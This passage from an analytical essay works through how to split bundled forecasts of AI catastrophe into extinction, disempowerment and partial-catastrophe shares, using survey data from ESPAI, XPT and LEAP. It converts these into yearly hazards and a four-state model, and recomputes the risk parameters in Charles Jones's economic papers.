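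The guess is especially unreliable for small groups. For the five AI experts who scored highest at predicting other people's forecasts, Hadshar gives medians of 3% for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for extinction. The ratio is 8%, a third of the ratio for all the AI experts. With five people, each median is one person's answer, so the 8% may come from dividing one expert's extinction forecast by another's catastrophe forecast.

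### Why means add, and who dominates them

The means of the shares always add up to the mean of their total. In the table of three forecasters, 5% and 6.7% add up to 11.7%. The web summary of MIT's Delphi study of AI risks, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports means. That suits a survey in which each expert divides their probability among levels of severity, because the averages for the levels still add up to 100%.

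Averaging is the only simple method with this property. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) describes a result that Kevin McConway and Carl Wagner proved in the early 1980s. Suppose a method combines the forecasts for each event separately, uses the same rule every time, and keeps any answer on which everyone agrees. If it must also turn consistent individual forecasts into consistent group forecasts, it has to be an average, though it may give some people more weight than others. Taking medians fits this description but is not averaging, so it must sometimes turn consistent individual forecasts into inconsistent group forecasts.

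Forecasters often prefer geometric averages, which give less influence to a single high answer, but these don't add up either. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that combining two mutually exclusive events before pooling forecasts this way can give a different result from combining them afterwards. Suppose one person gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9%, and another gives 9% and 1%. The geometric average is 3% for each outcome and 90% for neither, and rescaling these to add up to 100% gives about 3.1%, 3.1% and 93.8%. The pooled total for the two outcomes is about 6%, although each person's total was 10%.

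The disadvantage of means is that a few people can determine them. Suppose nine forecasters put the total at 2% and think extinction is a tenth of it, while one puts the total at 80% and thinks extinction is nine-tenths of it. The mean total is 9.8% and the mean for extinction is 7.4%, so extinction's share of the mean is 75%. Nine of the ten people think the share is 10%. If U is each person's total and s is the extinction share they believe in, then

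mean extinction ÷ mean total = sum of (U × s) ÷ sum of U.

The ratio of the means is an average of everyone's shares, weighted by how much risk each person sees. This weighting is right for someone who wants the group's average probability of extinction, but the ratio poorly describes what a typical member thinks.

XPT's data show how much the choice matters in practice. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted the participants' forecasts for 2100 into yearly risks and summarized them in several ways, leaving out answers of exactly zero, any one of which would make a geometric mean zero. Dividing the figures for AI by those for all causes gives AI's share of extinction risk:

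| Summary | Extinction from AI, per year | Extinction from any cause, per year | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.165% | 73% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.0287% | 45% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.0136% | 40% |

Nearly the same people answered both questions, so almost all of the difference between 40% and 73% comes from the choice of summary statistic. AI's share is probably highest when calculated from the means because the forecasters who saw the most risk attributed most of it to AI. The choice of statistic has an even larger effect on the estimated size of the risk, since the mean for AI is about 22 times the geometric mean.

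### A 5% bundle and someone else's extinction forecast

A common shortcut is to take the total from one source and the extinction forecast from another. For example, ESPAI's median of 5% can be the total, and the extinction forecast can come from XPT or from Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to extinction. Grace and colleagues list XPT medians for two other groups, 4.75% for general experts on existential risk and 2% for experts on nuclear weapons and biology.

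| Source of the extinction figure | Extinction | Left for disempowerment | Implied extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, general existential risk experts | 4.75% | 0.25% | 95% |
| XPT, AI experts | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| XPT, nuclear and biology experts | 2% | 3% | 40% |
| Greenblatt, if the whole bundle is takeover | 1.25% (25% of 5%) | 3.75% | 25% |
| XPT, superforecasters | 0.38% | 4.62% | 8% |

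By this method, extinction could be anywhere from less than a tenth of the risk to almost all of it, and sampling error widens the range further. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median, which implies a share between 10% and 200%. The share can exceed 100% only because the total and the part come from different people.

Each combination also mixes forecasts that differ in several other ways:

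| | ESPAI, general version | XPT | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who answered** | 1,321 AI researchers | 29 AI experts; 88 superforecasters; the other groups | One AI safety researcher |
| **When** | October 2023 | June to October 2022 | September 2025 |
| **Time limit** | None | 2100 | Any takeover date, then 300 years |
| **Event** | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Population below 5,000 | Death of every human, given a takeover |

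The most serious difference is in who answered. XPT's AI experts were more worried about extinction than most AI researchers seem to be, so their answer to ESPAI's question might well have been above 5%. If it had been 12%, extinction would be 25% of their total. The superforecasters might have answered 1%, which would make their share 38%. These totals are invented, but they reverse the order in the table. The table's shares, 60% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters, depend on giving both groups the same total, which neither group chose.

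The different time limits have the opposite effect, because an extinction in 2150 counts in ESPAI's total but not in XPT's figure. Using ESPAI's 100-year version, which runs only to 2123, removes most of this mismatch. Its median was also 5%, so the arithmetic doesn't change.

Greenblatt's 25% is the probability of extinction given a takeover, so applying it to ESPAI's 5% doesn't depend on how likely Greenblatt thinks a takeover is. But ESPAI's category also covers outcomes without a takeover. Suppose that 1 of the 5 percentage points is extinction through a weapon that people build with AI, and the other 4 are takeover. Extinction is then 1% + (25% × 4%) = 2%, or 40% of the total. If that 1 point is instead a slow loss of influence without a takeover, extinction is 1%, or 20% of the total. Some respondents may also have left out takeovers that leave survivors comfortable, since the question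 asks about disempowerment as severe as extinction. That would raise extinction's share.

The shares also depend on which total is used. Replacing 5% with ESPAI's mean of 16.2% would cut the AI experts' share from 60% to 19% and the superforecasters' from 8% to 2%. This would mix a mean with a median, but many informal comparisons of p(doom) figures do the same.

### Each forecaster's own share

A better method is to divide each person's extinction forecast by their total catastrophe forecast before summarizing the results. The population, date and wording then match, and a share can exceed 100% only if the person contradicted themselves.

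LEAP did this for AI's share of all catastrophic risk and found a median of 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. In the rapid case, dividing the Forecasting Research Institute's two median forecasts (10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause) also happens to give 67%. Dividing medians can therefore work well, but readers need the individual answers to check whether it has.

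XPT's public data allow the same calculation for extinction's share of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's data and code package, *xpt-lib*, includes individual forecasts with anonymous user IDs, the tournament stage and the experts' specialties. An analyst could match each person's final forecasts for AI catastrophe and AI extinction by 2100, then divide the second by the first. Grilo used the tournament's data to study how widely forecasts vary on each question, but didn't report this ratio. The 25% and 18% shares from XPT's medians are therefore still stand-ins for a share calculated from individual forecasts.

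A person who gave 0% to both extinction and catastrophe would have no extinction share, and one who gave extinction a higher probability than catastrophe made a mistake that the analyst should report. Someone who typed 0.0001% for both would have a share of 100%, but probably meant only that neither would happen. A second median, limited to people who gave catastrophe at least 1%, would exclude such answers. The analyst could also publish the share weighted by each person's total catastrophe probability, which is the figure required for an economic model that uses the group's mean probability. At most 29 AI experts gave both forecasts, so their median share would still be quite uncertain.

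The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives some idea of how much shares might differ between people concerned about AI and skeptics. Dividing each group's median for existential catastrophe (extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by its median for AI killing over 60% of humanity within five years gives 63% for the concerned group (20 ÷ 32) and 12% for the skeptics (0.12 ÷ 1).

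These are ratios of medians again, and the events aren't strictly nested, because a slow collapse might never kill 60% of people within five years. But one skeptic's own forecasts were 0.2% and 1.5%, a ratio of 13%, close to the group's. If the gap between the groups is real, people who think catastrophe is more likely also expect it to be more final, and an average of the two shares would describe neither group.

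### Carrying the uncertainty into a model

An economic modeller who has only a bundled total has to make an assumption about extinction's share of it. The simplest assumption that reflects how little is known is that the share could be anything from none to all of the total. If the total is 5%, the modeller can run the model once with extinction at 0% and once at 5%, and check whether the conclusion changes.

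Another way is to put a probability distribution, or prior, on the share itself. Three possible priors for a 5% total give the following results:

| Prior for the extinction share | Mean probability of extinction | Middle 90% of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 2.5% | 0.25% to 4.75% |
| 1% to 10% is as likely as 10% to 100%, spread evenly on a log scale | 1.1% | 0.06% to 4.0% |
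| Low shares are likelier, with a mean of 25% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3) | 1.25% | 0.08% to 3.2% |

The first two priors are both meant to express ignorance, but the mean of one is more than twice the mean of the other. The first treats a move from 1% to 11% as equal to a move from 81% to 91%, while the second treats a move from 1% to 10% as equal to a move from 10% to 100%. Neither is obviously right. The third takes its mean from Greenblatt's estimate, so it depends on the assumption that the whole bundle is takeover. For all three priors, the top of the range is at least 19 times the bottom.

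This range is still too narrow, because it treats the 5% total as certain. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 20%, and extinction's share of it is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the total is. The mean probability of extinction is then 4.3%, and the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 0.12% to 17%.

That calculation assumes that the total and the share are unrelated, which may well be false. In the group of ten forecasters above, the mean total is 9.8% and the mean share is 18%. Multiplying them gives 1.8% for extinction, but the group's actual mean is 7.4%, four times as high, because the person with the highest total also had the highest share. The concerned group also had both a higher total and a higher share than the skeptical group. A modeller who draws totals and shares at random should therefore correlate them positively or use complete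 forecasts from individual people.

Finding the share at which the conclusion would change is often more useful. Suppose a model supports slower AI development whenever the chance of extinction is above 1%. If the total chance of catastrophe is 5%, that means an extinction share above 20%. The probability of that is 80% under the first prior and 35% under the second, so the recommendation would depend largely on the choice of prior, and the modeller should show both results.

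Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs the benefits of faster science against the added danger from engineered pathogens, using the forecasts of XPT's superforecasters and experts separately. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply 20 times as much yearly mortality as the superforecasters' and 140 times as much yearly extinction risk. The ratio of extinction risk to mortality is therefore seven times as high in the experts' forecasts. The experts' figures can be high enough to reverse the case for faster science, depending on how much value is assigned to the long-run future. With the superforecasters' figures, that value would have to be extremely high to reverse the case.

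## From shares to a yearly hazard for each outcome

Clancy's model uses a risk for each year. Forecasters usually give a cumulative probability, the chance that an event happens before a stated date, so a modeller has to decide how to spread the risk over the years up to that date. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, h, which means catastrophe is equally likely in every year that begins without one.

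In a short interval dt, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 1 − h dt. Multiplying these chances over T years gives e^(−hT), which has to equal 1 − P, where P is the cumulative probability. Taking logarithms gives

h = −ln(1 − P) / T.

A 10% chance over 50 years becomes a hazard of 0.21% a year, close to the 0.2% from dividing 10% by 50. The logarithm matters much more for high probabilities. A 90% chance over 50 years becomes 4.6% a year, while simple division gives 1.8%.

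Now suppose that a catastrophe can be extinction, disempowerment or partial catastrophe, and that only the first one counts. Their hazards add up to the total, h. The chance that extinction comes first at time t is the chance of getting that far without any catastrophe, e^(−ht), times the extinction hazard, h_E. Adding this up over T years gives

P(extinction comes first, within T years) = (h_E / h) × (1 − e^(−hT)).

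The last factor is the total probability, P, so h_E / h is extinction's share of P, whatever the deadline. With constant hazards, each outcome's hazard is therefore its share times the total hazard. If extinction, disempowerment and partial catastrophe have probabilities of 2%, 3% and 5% over 50 years, their hazards are 0.042%, 0.063% and 0.105% a year.

Applying the first formula to extinction alone gives 0.040%, which is slightly too low because it ignores the worlds where another catastrophe came first. The error grows with the total probability. If the three probabilities were 12%, 18% and 30%, the extinction hazard would be 0.37% a year, but this shortcut would give 0.26%.

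### What LEAP's dates imply about timing

LEAP's ninth survey, from mid-2026, gave three deadlines for an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, so its answers can test whether a constant rate is reasonable. For a period between two deadlines, the hazard is ln((1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)) divided by the number of years between them. The Forecasting Research Institute published the median expert probabilities, which give these hazards:

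| Period | Rapid progress: probability by the end | Rapid progress: hazard per year | Slow progress: probability by the end | Slow progress: hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to 2030 | 1% | 0.22% | 0.08% | 0.017% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 5% | 0.21% | 1% | 0.046% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 10% | 0.11% | 2% | 0.020% |
| One constant rate to 2100 | 10% | 0.14% | 2% | 0.027% |

If AI progress is rapid, the yearly hazard stays nearly level until 2050 and then halves. A constant hazard of 0.14% a year would give the right cumulative risk for 2100, but only 0.6% by 2030 and 3.4% by 2050. A model that used this constant rate and discounted the future would understate the expected harm, because it would place too much of the risk in later years. The hazards for the later periods are rough, because they are calculated by comparing medians for different dates.

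In the slow scenario, the hazard nearly triples after 2030 before falling again, possibly because the most dangerous systems arrive later. In LEAP's eighth survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if this happens, experts put a 25% chance on agreement by 2039 and a 50% chance on agreement by 2050. Multiplying these by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Someone who thinks AI can take over only after AGI exists should expect the takeover hazard to start low and rise, which a constant rate can't represent.

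The fall after 2050 could reflect experts' uncertainty about whether AI is dangerous, rather than an expectation that the world will become safer. Suppose an expert gives a 13% chance that AI is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe at a rate of 2% a year, and an 87% chance that it poses no such danger. The cumulative forecasts would be 1.1% by 2030, 5.0% by 2050 and 10.1% by 2100, almost exactly LEAP's medians. The hazard is constant in each case, but the average falls because each decade without a catastrophe is evidence that AI poses no such danger. This matters for a model in which society can learn and respond, because the yearly risk in the dangerous case is about ten times the average of 0.2%.

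Extinction's share of the hazard also changes over time. The XPT medians that Hadshar gives for AI experts imply a share of 6% up to 2030, 23% from 2031 to 2050 and 27% after that. These are shares of the risk added in each period, so the later ones differ slightly from the cumulative shares. Applied to LEAP's rapid scenario, they give extinction hazards of about 0.013%, 0.048% and 0.029% a year. Extinction risk would then peak in the middle period, even though catastrophe risk is highest at the start. The calculation assumes that LEAP's experts would divide their forecasts as XPT's 30 specialists did in 2022, which nobody has checked.

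### Questions without a date

ESPAI's general version has no deadline, so there is no T to divide by and its median of 5% can't be converted into a yearly hazard. The hazard can't be constant, because any constant hazard above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. The respondent must expect the danger to fade, but we can't tell from the answer when. A total of 5% could come from a hazard of 0.51% a year for ten years or 0.0051% a year for a thousand years, followed in either case by zero.

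The 100-year version can be converted to a yearly rate. Its median of 5% becomes 0.051% a year, and its mean of 14.4% becomes 0.16%. These hazards cover all the bundled outcomes together, so getting the hazard for extinction alone still requires an extinction share. Amodei's 25% can't be converted to a yearly risk because it has neither a deadline nor a defined event.

### Four states instead of one event

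The share formula stops at the first catastrophe. That works for extinction, but history continues after the other two outcomes.

A partial catastrophe can happen more than once. For disasters that kill over 10% of humanity, repeats hardly matter, because a hazard of 0.2% a year for 75 years gives a 14% chance of at least one and only a 1% chance of two or more. Repeats matter a lot for smaller disasters. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, which implies a hazard of 3.9% a year. If such events were independent, the chance of two or more by then would be about 25%.

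Successive disasters probably wouldn't be independent, because the first could lower or raise the hazard of another. Some LEAP panelists expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings, leading governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one, so a disaster that damaged them could leave people more exposed to the next.

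Disempowerment can also lead to extinction, years or centuries later. A model with four states can represent all of this. At any moment the world is in a normal state, in a partial catastrophe, disempowered or extinct. Let N, C, D and X be the probabilities of these states. The probabilities then change as follows:

dN/dt = rC − (c + d + e)N

dC/dt = cN − (r + d′ + e′)C

dD/dt = dN + d′C − xD

dX/dt = eN + e′C + xD

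Each small letter is the yearly rate of one transition:

| Transition | Rate | Published forecasts that inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to partial catastrophe | c | XPT and LEAP, after removing extinctions and deadly takeovers |
| Normal to disempowered | d | No group forecast of this alone; ESPAI combines it with extinction, and a few individuals have forecast takeover |
| Normal to extinct | e | XPT, but its figure covers every route to extinction |
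| Partial catastrophe to normal | r | None |
| Partial catastrophe to disempowered | d′ | None |
| Partial catastrophe to extinct | e′ | None that separates it from the initial disaster |
| Disempowered to extinct | x | Greenblatt's 25% within 300 years of a takeover, which includes immediate deaths |

Extinction has no transitions to any other state, and disempowerment has no transition back to normal because the loss of control is permanent by definition. A takeover that people might still reverse counts as a partial catastrophe until it becomes clear whether it is permanent.

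Forecasts inform the rates out of the normal state much better than the other rates, but the other rates can matter too. As an invented example, suppose recovery from a partial catastrophe takes 20 years on average, so r is 5% a year, and d′ and e′ are each 0.25% a year. About 91% of partial catastrophes would then end in recovery, 4.5% in disempowerment and 4.5% in extinction. If partial catastrophes began at a rate of 0.2% a year, they would eventually add 0.009% a year to the extinction risk.

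XPT's forecast for extinction by 2100 already includes extinction by all these routes. A modeller who used the experts' 3% to set e, and then added extinctions that follow partial catastrophes and takeovers, would end up above 3%. A better method is to choose the other rates first and then adjust e until X reaches 3% in 2100.

### Counting deaths after a takeover once

Deaths after a takeover are especially easy to count twice. Suppose takeovers happen at 0.4% a year and a quarter of them end in extinction. One correct approach is to send all takeovers to the disempowered state and let a quarter of those worlds die out later. Another is to send a quarter of takeovers straight to extinction, at 0.1% a year, and the rest to disempowerment, at 0.3% a year.

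Counting the extinction share twice overstates the risk. If a quarter of takeovers go straight to extinction, and x is then set so that a quarter of the disempowered worlds also die out, the extinction risk becomes 0.1% + (0.3% × 25%) = 0.175% a year, which is 75% higher than the correct 0.1%.

The modeller could prevent this with a time limit, treating extinction within five years of a takeover as direct and anything later as a transition out of disempowerment. Greenblatt's 25% covers both, and he expects most of the deaths within a few years. Suppose 20 of the 25 percentage points fall within five years and the other 5 within the following 295. Of the 80% of takeovers that humanity survives at first, 6.25% would end in extinction later, so x would be about 0.022% a year. Spreading the full 25% evenly over 300 years would give 0.096% a year, but it would postpone most of the deaths by generations,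 with only 7% of takeovers having led to extinction after 75 years.

### Weights for the scenarios

LEAP's catastrophe forecasts to 2100 depend on the pace of AI progress, so calculating a single hazard requires a probability for each of its three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid). In the moderate scenario, AI is an effective collaborator that can do almost any freelance software job that would take a person five days. The institute's highlights include no catastrophe forecast for this scenario.

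The figures in LEAP's first survey, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, are predicted shares of a panel vote rather than the probabilities needed as weights. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows how far such a share can be from a probability. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might expect most panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a minority to choose it even if it doesn't. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so this person's best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two possible vote shares, about 35%. Under absolute error, it would be about 20%.

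The same reasoning also works backwards, from an expected vote share to a probability. If 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% would choose it otherwise, an expected vote share of 23% implies only a 4% chance of rapid progress. If the panel always voted unanimously and correctly, that share would imply a 23% chance. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead.

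The institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote can be counted and used to score the forecasts. Karger also argued that it is useful to know what a stubborn panelist expects everyone else to say. These reasons justify including the question, but not using the answers as weights. titotal recommends also asking for the plain probability and including at least one question that can be scored.

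In a later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did ask economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public for their "subjective probability" of each scenario, using very similar descriptions. The average economist gave 14% to rapid progress and 47% to moderate progress, leaving 39% for slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name (2026). AI experts gave rapid and moderate progress a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

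The missing forecast for moderate progress matters more than the choice between these weights. If the moderate scenario is at least as dangerous as the slow one and no more dangerous than the rapid one, the average risk of catastrophe by 2050 falls in these ranges:

| Source of the weights | Rapid | Moderate | Slow | Moderate as safe as slow | Moderate as dangerous as rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
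| LEAP vote shares | 23% | 49% | 28% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Economists' probabilities | 14% | 47% | 39% | 1.6% | 3.4% |

LEAP's experts also gave a median forecast of 2% for 2050 without conditioning on a scenario, which is consistent with both rows. This forecast is the better source for an average hazard up to 2050 because it needs no scenario weights. It implies a hazard of 0.07% a year to 2030 and 0.09% a year from 2030 to 2050. For 2100, a modeller still has to combine the scenarios, and the economists' weights give a range of 3.1% to 6.9%.

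In all these surveys, respondents choose the scenario that best matches the world. The weight on slow progress therefore includes worlds with less progress than the slow scenario describes, where the risk from AI may well be below LEAP's 2%.

An economic model should also run each scenario separately and average the results at the end, because the pace of progress affects growth as well as risk. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the long run, compared with 2.5% when no scenario is specified. A model that combined the rapid scenario's growth with the average hazard would understate the risk these experts see in the worlds where AI brings the most growth.

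### The risk parameter in Charles Jones's papers

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has written two papers that weigh existential risk against AI's benefits or the cost of safety. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper published in a journal in 2024, describes the danger in its introduction as humans being "left behind or even annihilated", which covers disempowerment as well as extinction. In its model, however, the world either survives or ends, and the chance of surviving T years of AI use is e^(−δT).

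Jones tries values of 1% and 2% a year for δ and calls them "completely made up". The calculation uses no survey data. Even 1% a year is more than four times LEAP's hazard for a catastrophe under rapid progress, and about 80 times the extinction hazard up to 2030 implied by XPT's shares.

The result is very sensitive to δ. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and that a year of life is worth six times a person's yearly consumption. Using AI is then worthwhile at first only if δ is below 10% ÷ 6, or 1.67% a year. Under log utility, a common assumption about the value of extra consumption, the best choice at 1% is to use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance that humanity ends. At 2%, the best choice is to stop immediately. If the 2% came from a bundled forecast, though, δ should be only 0.5% if extinction is 25% of the bundle, or 1.5% if it is 75%. Both are below the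 cutoff, so using AI would be worthwhile at first with either extinction figure, but not with the bundled one. This doesn't show that AI is worth using, because the calculation now leaves out the other outcomes in the bundle.

A second model in the same paper calculates the largest one-time chance of everyone dying that society should accept, so it doesn't need an assumed level of risk. If people are more risk-averse than log utility implies, growth is 10% and life expectancy doesn't rise, the limit is 4.9%. ESPAI's median of 5% covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so the chance of extinction is below the limit if extinction makes up less than 98% of that figure.

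Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a one-time probability of extinction that applies at the end of a period of about ten years. The baseline is 1%, most simulations draw a value between 0% and 2%, and a further set goes up to 10%. This baseline is easy to confuse with the earlier paper's hazard of 1% a year, which adds up to 9.5% over ten years, nearly ten times as much.

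For the size of the risk, Jones cites ESPAI's medians of 5% and 10% and describes them as estimates of existential risk. The paper doesn't derive its 1% from them, so no bundled figure enters the equations directly. The survey does make 1% look cautious, though, and that impression depends on treating the bundle as mostly extinction and the risk as mostly near. The following table recalculates the ten-year extinction parameter under two shares:

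| Starting figure | Total over ten years | Extinction, 25% share | Extinction, 75% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's 1%, if it were a bundled total | 1% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| ESPAI's 100-year median of 5%, at a constant hazard | 0.51% | 0.13% | 0.38% |
| ESPAI's 100-year mean of 14.4%, at a constant hazard | 1.54% | 0.39% | 1.16% |
| ESPAI's median of 5%, if all the risk falls within ten years | 5% | 1.25% | 3.75% |

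The extinction parameter ranges from 0.13% to 3.75%, and the timing assumption affects it more than the share does. Jones's 1% is cautious if the typical respondent expects the danger within a decade, but not if they spread the risk over a century.

The low end matters because some risks, such as Jones's example of 0.1%, are too small to justify any spending in this model. Putting the paper's other baseline values into its condition for zero spending gives a cutoff of about 0.24%. In the second row of the table, a 25% share gives a risk below this cutoff and a 75% share gives one above it, so the share alone determines whether preventing extinction justifies any spending. Preventing disempowerment and partial catastrophe could justify more spending, but the extinction parameter doesn't measure how much.

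Extinction may also be the wrong event for the 2025 baseline, in which people care only about their own lives. As Jones notes in the earlier paper, such a person treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, because both mean a 10% chance of dying. The parameter should then be the expected share of people killed. If the ten-year risk of takeover is 1%, Greenblatt's estimates imply a 0.25% chance of extinction but about a 0.5% chance that a given person dies. In Jones's model, the best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP at 0.5% but only 0.6% of GDP at 0.25%. When Jones adds the welfare of future generations, the model needs a separate figure for extinction, because survivors of a partial catastrophe can have descendants.
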